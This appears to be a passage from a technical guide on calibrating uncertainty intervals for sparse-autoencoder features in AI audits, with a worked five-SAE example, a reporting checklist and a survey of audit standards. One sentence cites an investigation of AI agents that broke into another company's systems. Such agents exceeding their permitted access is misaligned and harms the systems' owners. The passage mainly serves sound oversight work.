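These calculations assume independent cases, but features from the same SAE aren't independent. In the Phoenix simulations, bootstrap coverage was 75 percent in one data set and 56 percent in another with the same settings, and Paatero and colleagues could not explain the difference. If 20 planted data sets supply 100 features each, and hits within a data set have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 results carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. Adding data sets therefore helps more than adding features to each data set.

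To widen the intervals, the auditor divides each error by the half-width of its interval and sorts the ratios. With 50 cases and a target of 95%, the 49th smallest ratio is the correction. If it is 1.8, the auditor multiplies every half-width by 1.8. A new case of the same kind will then fall inside its interval at least 95% of the time, on average over repeated tests.

That guarantee is an average over all cases, so intervals could contain the truth 99 percent of the time for common features but only 60 percent for rare ones. An auditor interested in a rare behaviour should calculate the correction using only rare planted features.

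### Miscalibrated intervals that still rank errors

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *FADO*. FADO is a causal-explanation method for tables of data that estimates how much an outcome would change if someone set a given column to a different value. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated tables whose true effects they could calculate, then computed bootstrap intervals from 100 resamples of each new table. The last column of the table below shows how well the bootstrap spread ranked the data columns by their actual error.

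| Kind of simulated data | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rank correlation of spread with error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, causes identifiable | 82% | 0.88 |
| Linear, causes not identifiable | 39% | 0.89 |
| Hidden common causes | 72% | 0.89 |
| Effects from small neural networks | 56% | 0.66 |
| Mixture | 65% | 0.78 |

(In the last two rows, overall coverage is lower than the separate figures for columns with and without an effect, which can't be right if all three cover the same columns, so those rows are less reliable.)

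Coverage was worst where the data fit several causal structures equally well. For columns with a real effect, only 25 percent of the intervals contained the truth. FADO averages over the possible structures, and each resample gives nearly the same wrong average. The bootstrap has the same weakness with rotational ambiguity.

The spread was still a good guide to which estimates were worst. When Flaxman and colleagues dropped the columns with the largest spread, the average error among the rest fell steadily, while dropping columns at random made no difference. Part of this pattern may be easy to produce, because a column unrelated to the outcome tends to have both a small spread and a small error. But the built-in uncertainty of a rival method, CausalPFN, had almost no correlation with its errors, although the researchers were using it outside its intended purpose.

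An auditor can still use uncalibrated intervals to decide which features to check first, but should describe them as a measure of spread, without the "95%" label.

### Whether calibration carries over to a real model

The FADO figures also show that a correction calibrated in one setting can fail in another. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals need to be about 1.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage on identifiable data, and 3.9 times as wide on non-identifiable data. An auditor who calibrated on identifiable data and applied the same correction to non-identifiable data would report 95% coverage when the actual coverage was about 54%.

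SAE benchmarks disagree in a similar way. Matryoshka SAEs were among the types that recovered almost nothing when Korznikov and colleagues planted equally common features, but they were the best type in SynthSAEBench. The benchmarks differ in SAE size, how crowded the features are and how the features depend on one another. Nobody knows which settings are closer to a real language model.

Some evidence suggests that results from planted features transfer to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in real models. For example, probes beat SAE features, and allowing more active features raises sensitivity but lowers precision. But these patterns concern which methods do better, and a simulation can rank methods correctly while badly misestimating how often their intervals contain the truth.

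Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails when every concept is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real model, where some concepts are curved and others may have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. This argument gives a stronger reason to reject an interval method that fails on planted data than to trust one that passes. Even a rejection can be wrong, because a simulation can also be harder than a real model, for example if it packs in too many features.

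An auditor can at least check whether the simulation resembles the real case without knowing the truth. If 95 percent of the features recur in nearly every run on the planted data, but just over half do in GPT-2, the simulation is too easy and its coverage will probably be too high. The auditor can also compare explained variance and feature frequencies. If several simulations pass these checks, the auditor should report the lowest coverage among them.

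Auditors can also plant features in real activations. Flaxman and colleagues similarly took real columns from an earlier study and simulated only the outcome. For an SAE, the auditor could choose a direction, add it to the model's activations on a chosen set of tokens, train the SAE on the result and check whether the intervals contain the added direction. This keeps the real background of correlated and curved concepts, and the auditor can make the planted feature as rare as the behaviour under investigation. An added direction may still be easier to find than a concept the model learned, because it has no related concepts to mix with. The test also can't calibrate claims about a feature's effects, since the model never learned to use the added direction.

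## Writing the uncertainty into an audit report

Brown and colleagues drew up a list of the details researchers should report with PMF results, because published studies differed widely in what they described and word limits often kept important details out. Auditors can use much of this list for SAEs and put most of the details in an appendix.

### What carries over from PMF

| What a PMF study should report | What an SAE audit should report | Status |
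|---|---|---|
| $Q$, expected $Q$, and how $Q$ changed with other numbers of factors | Reconstruction error at every dictionary size and sparsity level tried | Applies, except for expected $Q$ |
| Species or samples with an unusually high $Q$ | Kinds of text with an unusually high error | Applies |
| Constraints on the solution | Constraints on the directions or their order | Applies |
| Bootstrap: number of resamples, percentiles, matched and unmatched factors | Retraining: number of runs, what changed between them, matched and unmatched features | Applies |
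| Measurement uncertainties and any adjustments | Scaling of the activations, and the extra loss allowed in a displacement analysis | Needs a substitute |
| Lower limit for contributions | The sparsifier, and whether activities can be negative | Needs a substitute |
| Reduced weight for outliers | Treatment of extremely large activations | Needs a substitute |
| Displacement: values left out, any fall in $Q$, factor swaps | Features turned, range of angles at each loss limit, any fall in loss, feature swaps | Needs a substitute |
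| Combined method: the same items for every resample | Displacement repeated in several retrained SAEs | Needs a substitute, untested |
| Missing values, readings below the detection limit, readings of zero or less | Nothing, because activations are exact | Lapses |
| Weight given to total particle mass | Nothing | Lapses |

Brown and colleagues also want reports to include the interval ratio of the species that identify each factor. For a feature, the closest substitutes are the precision and sensitivity of its label.

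Analysts sometimes replace readings below the detection limit with a fixed value, and Brown and colleagues warn that none of the error analyses can estimate the resulting bias. An auditor who removes some tokens before training, such as those with extremely large activations, may cause a similar bias and should say so.

The advice to publish both solutions when neither is satisfactory also applies to audits. If a feature is a single direction in a small dictionary but splits into three in a larger one, the auditor should report both results.

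Their own article shows why small details matter. The match rate for the copper factor in the six-factor Sacramento solution is 88 percent in the text but 94 percent in a table. The settings list the seed as random, so two runs could differ, but with 400 resamples each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Readers can't tell which figure to use or what else changed.

### A checklist for SAE audits

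For each feature that supports a conclusion, the auditor should state:

1. Settings tried: every dictionary size, sparsity level, layer and type of SAE, including the rejected ones.
2. Seeds: the number of SAEs, their seeds, and whether the training text and its order changed too.
3. Matching rule: the similarity measure, the threshold, and whether two features could share a partner.
4. Resampling unit: tokens, documents, transcripts or test scenarios, and the number of resamples.
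5. Reappearance rate: the number of other runs with a match, out of all other runs, with an interval.
6. Alternatives found: how far the feature could turn at each loss limit, and towards which rivals.
7. Label test: precision and sensitivity on new texts, and the rival labels tested.
8. Effect test: the intervention, the prompts, the controls, the number of features tested, and the size of the effect with an interval.
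9. Coverage test: how often the same procedure captured planted values.

If the auditor skipped a test, the entry should read "not done".

The first item guards against selective reporting. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to tune their methods on separate data from those used for the final results. An auditor can keep the data separate by choosing features on one set of transcripts and measuring them on another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and recommends registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

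The checklist would be more useful as a machine-readable file. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a signed and dated "uncertainty certificate" that would contain a score, its interval, the method, the bootstrap settings and the seed. A second auditor could then rerun the calculation without guessing the settings.

### An invented example with five SAEs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a "security bypass" feature is active more often in a new version of a model than in the old one. The auditor trains five SAEs on activations from both versions, matches the feature across the SAEs, and runs the same prompts through both versions. In the five SAEs, the share of responses that activate the feature rises by 3.1, 2.4, 2.8, 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points. Resampling the prompts gives each estimate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

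The auditor would report $3.1 \pm 1.96 \times 0.4$, or 2.3 to 3.9 points, using the first SAE alone. That interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and the fourth SAE's estimate is well outside it.

To include the choice of SAE, the auditor starts with the mean of the five estimates, 2.36, and calculates the variance between them:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(d_i - 2.36)^2 = 0.733$$

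Averaging five SAEs divides this variance by five. The prompt variance, $0.4^2 = 0.16$, stays whole because all five SAEs read the same prompts. If those prompts happen to exaggerate the change, they can push all five estimates up together, and averaging won't help. The standard error of the mean is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.733}{5} + 0.16} = 0.55$$

Five values give only a rough estimate of the variance between SAEs, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 would be too small. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives 2.78, which makes the interval $2.36 \pm 1.54$, or about 0.8 to 3.9 points.

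This multiplier is cautious, since only the variance between SAEs depends on five values. A standard approximation that accounts for this gives about 1.2 to 3.5. Adding the whole prompt variance is slightly cautious too, because the prompts won't affect all five SAEs in exactly the same way.

A common mistake would be to pool the results as if each SAE had been run on its own prompts and the SAEs differed only by chance. This would give a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{5} = 0.18$, about a third of the correct value.

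The interval also assumes that the auditor chose the feature before looking at the change. The first SAE has the largest estimate, which might be because the auditor searched that SAE for features that changed a lot. If the auditor did this, they should leave the first SAE out of the calculation. The other four SAEs give a mean of 2.2 and an interval of about 0.3 to 4.1.

If an auditor reports intervals for several features and wants all the intervals to be right at once, each one needs to be wider. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which also deals with comparisons between model versions, points out that separate intervals don't give a joint guarantee. With three features, a simple correction raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 3.96, and the interval here becomes about 0.2 to 4.6.

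The interval still leaves out any error that all five SAEs share. Suppose the feature misses half of all security bypasses in both versions and never activates when there isn't one. The estimate from every SAE would then be about half of the true change, and training more SAEs wouldn't reveal the problem. The interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of dictionary size and sparsity, from other dictionaries that fit equally well, and from differences between the test prompts and real use. It also doesn't show that the feature caused anything.

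### When some runs have no match

Suppose the fourth SAE had no match for the feature. If the auditor dropped that SAE, the other four would give a mean of 2.7 and an interval of about 1.4 to 4.1. The result would look stronger because one SAE had failed to reproduce the feature.

Dropping runs that lack a matching feature biases the result because they are not missing at random. The feature may have merged with a neighbour or split into parts, and the estimate would probably have differed most in those runs. Recording a change of zero would also be wrong, since a missing feature does not show whether the model changed.

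The auditor should first report the number of runs that contain the feature, out of all runs. Duan and Qiu likewise keep failed cases in the denominator in their benchmark of electrocardiogram models.

The next step is to measure something that exists in every run, such as the combined contribution of a small group of related features. In Duan and Qiu's tests on a second collection of recordings, matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model, while the subspaces spanned by the most active features overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. This comparison favours the subspaces, because each could contain up to 256 of the 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about a third on the usual measure. A smaller group would be a stricter test. A probe trained on the raw activations is another option, and it doesn't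 require matching features between runs.

An auditor who still wants to report the single feature can check how much the missing run matters by assuming a range of values for it. Suppose the change in that run could plausibly have been anywhere from −1 to 4 points. At 4, the five-SAE interval would be about 1.6 to 4.3. At −1, it would be about −0.4 to 4.3, which includes zero. The auditor should then say that the claim that the feature became more active depends on the value assumed for an SAE that doesn't contain it.

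### Three levels of analysis

The number of SAEs an auditor can train largely determines what the auditor can claim. The label and effect tests require no new SAEs, so audits at every level should include them.

| Level | SAE trainings | Analysis | What the auditor can say if the results are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5 | One setting, with new seeds and new text | All four other runs contain the feature, and the estimate varies by this much between SAEs |
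| Middle | 15 | 11 at one setting, 4 at other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, plus displacement of the main features | The feature's reappearance rate is at least 0.69 for this recipe, the finding survives other settings, and a search found no rival that fits as well |
| Full | 15, plus about 220 on planted data | The middle version, plus a coverage test on 20 planted data sets with 11 SAEs each | Intervals from this procedure contained the planted values this often |

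The minimum version supports an interval like the one in the example, but a match in all four runs doesn't show that most runs would produce the feature.

In the example, doubling the number of prompts would shrink the interval's half-width from 1.54 to about 1.32 points. Doubling the number of SAEs would shrink it to about 1.09, mostly because ten values allow a smaller multiplier. New prompts require far less computation, though, so an auditor with a small budget should usually add them first.

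The 220 extra trainings in the full version would take two to three days on a single H100, because planted data sets can be small. Training the 15 SAEs for the real model could well take more computation.

### Auditors who receive one ready-made SAE

Many outside auditors won't be able to retrain anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors have a few weeks to a few months and can only query the model from outside. They get white-box access to all of a company's models only at the third level, in an engagement lasting several years. Recent practice has been even more restrictive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems involved three researchers, who worked for six days on seven agreed questions and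 could not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and found that auditors can sometimes trade access, data and computing power against one another. More data and a larger analysis model improved estimates of a classifier's bias more than deeper access did. But access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another.

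Running more prompts can't replace retraining the SAE. In the five-SAE example, an auditor with only the first SAE could run a million prompts and get a tiny standard error. The standard deviation between SAEs would still be about 0.86 points, and the auditor couldn't estimate it from one SAE. If someone had measured that variation for a similar model, the auditor could use that figure. The interval around 3.1 would then be about 0.5 to 5.7, though this assumes the two models are alike.

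An auditor with only one SAE can still run several checks. Resampling the prompts and testing the label require only the SAE and the model's activations, while the effect test also requires permission to intervene. The codes show which features are nearly always active together and might therefore rotate. Lim and colleagues' single-run classifier can flag features that may not recur. With raw activations, the auditor can also train a probe and check whether it finds the same change.

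The auditor should also ask the developer how many SAEs it trained and why it supplied this one. A developer that trained ten could hand over the one with the most reassuring features. It would be better for the auditor to write the retraining script and choose the seeds, and for the developer to run it. The developer could then return only the match results and estimates, which would reveal much less about the model than its activations would.

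If none of this is possible, the report needs a sentence such as "This interval reflects the choice of prompts and treats the supplied SAE as fixed." The auditor should then present the feature as a lead and base the main conclusion on a probe or a behavioural test.

### What audit standards ask for

No audit standard or evaluation guideline from 2025 or 2026 seems to require intervals for features or other findings about a model's internals, though several require them for test scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, sets a confidence interval or similar measure as the minimum. For full credit, developers must also state the number of evaluation runs.

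The International Network's guide likewise calls for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, but it covers only automated evaluations of a model's responses. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. If a feature analysis counts as a model evaluation, an auditor could argue that a feature found in only one training run fails the reproducibility requirement.

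The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST AI 800-3 is closer to what SAE audits need. It applies statistical models to benchmark results from 22 language models to divide the variation in those results among its sources. An auditor could use the same kind of statistical model to separate variation between prompts from variation between SAEs.

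Researchers have proposed more demanding rules. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits, and they recommend routinely reporting measures of stability. A checklist for research papers, included in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), comes closest to what an audit report needs. Authors must state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the model's initialization, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

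People don't always follow written guidance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave no measure of variability. Those results were ordinary performance measures, whose statistics are far simpler than those of SAE features.

There is a reasonable case against requiring calibrated intervals for features now. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that frontier AI audits do not yet have detailed, widely accepted criteria, and warns against standards that lock in immature practices. For example, a rule that every feature must recur in 90 percent of runs could lead auditors to discard the rare features they most need. Standards bodies could take less risk by requiring auditors to disclose the number of SAEs, the matching rule, the unmatched runs and what each interval holds fixed, without setting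 a pass mark for any of them.
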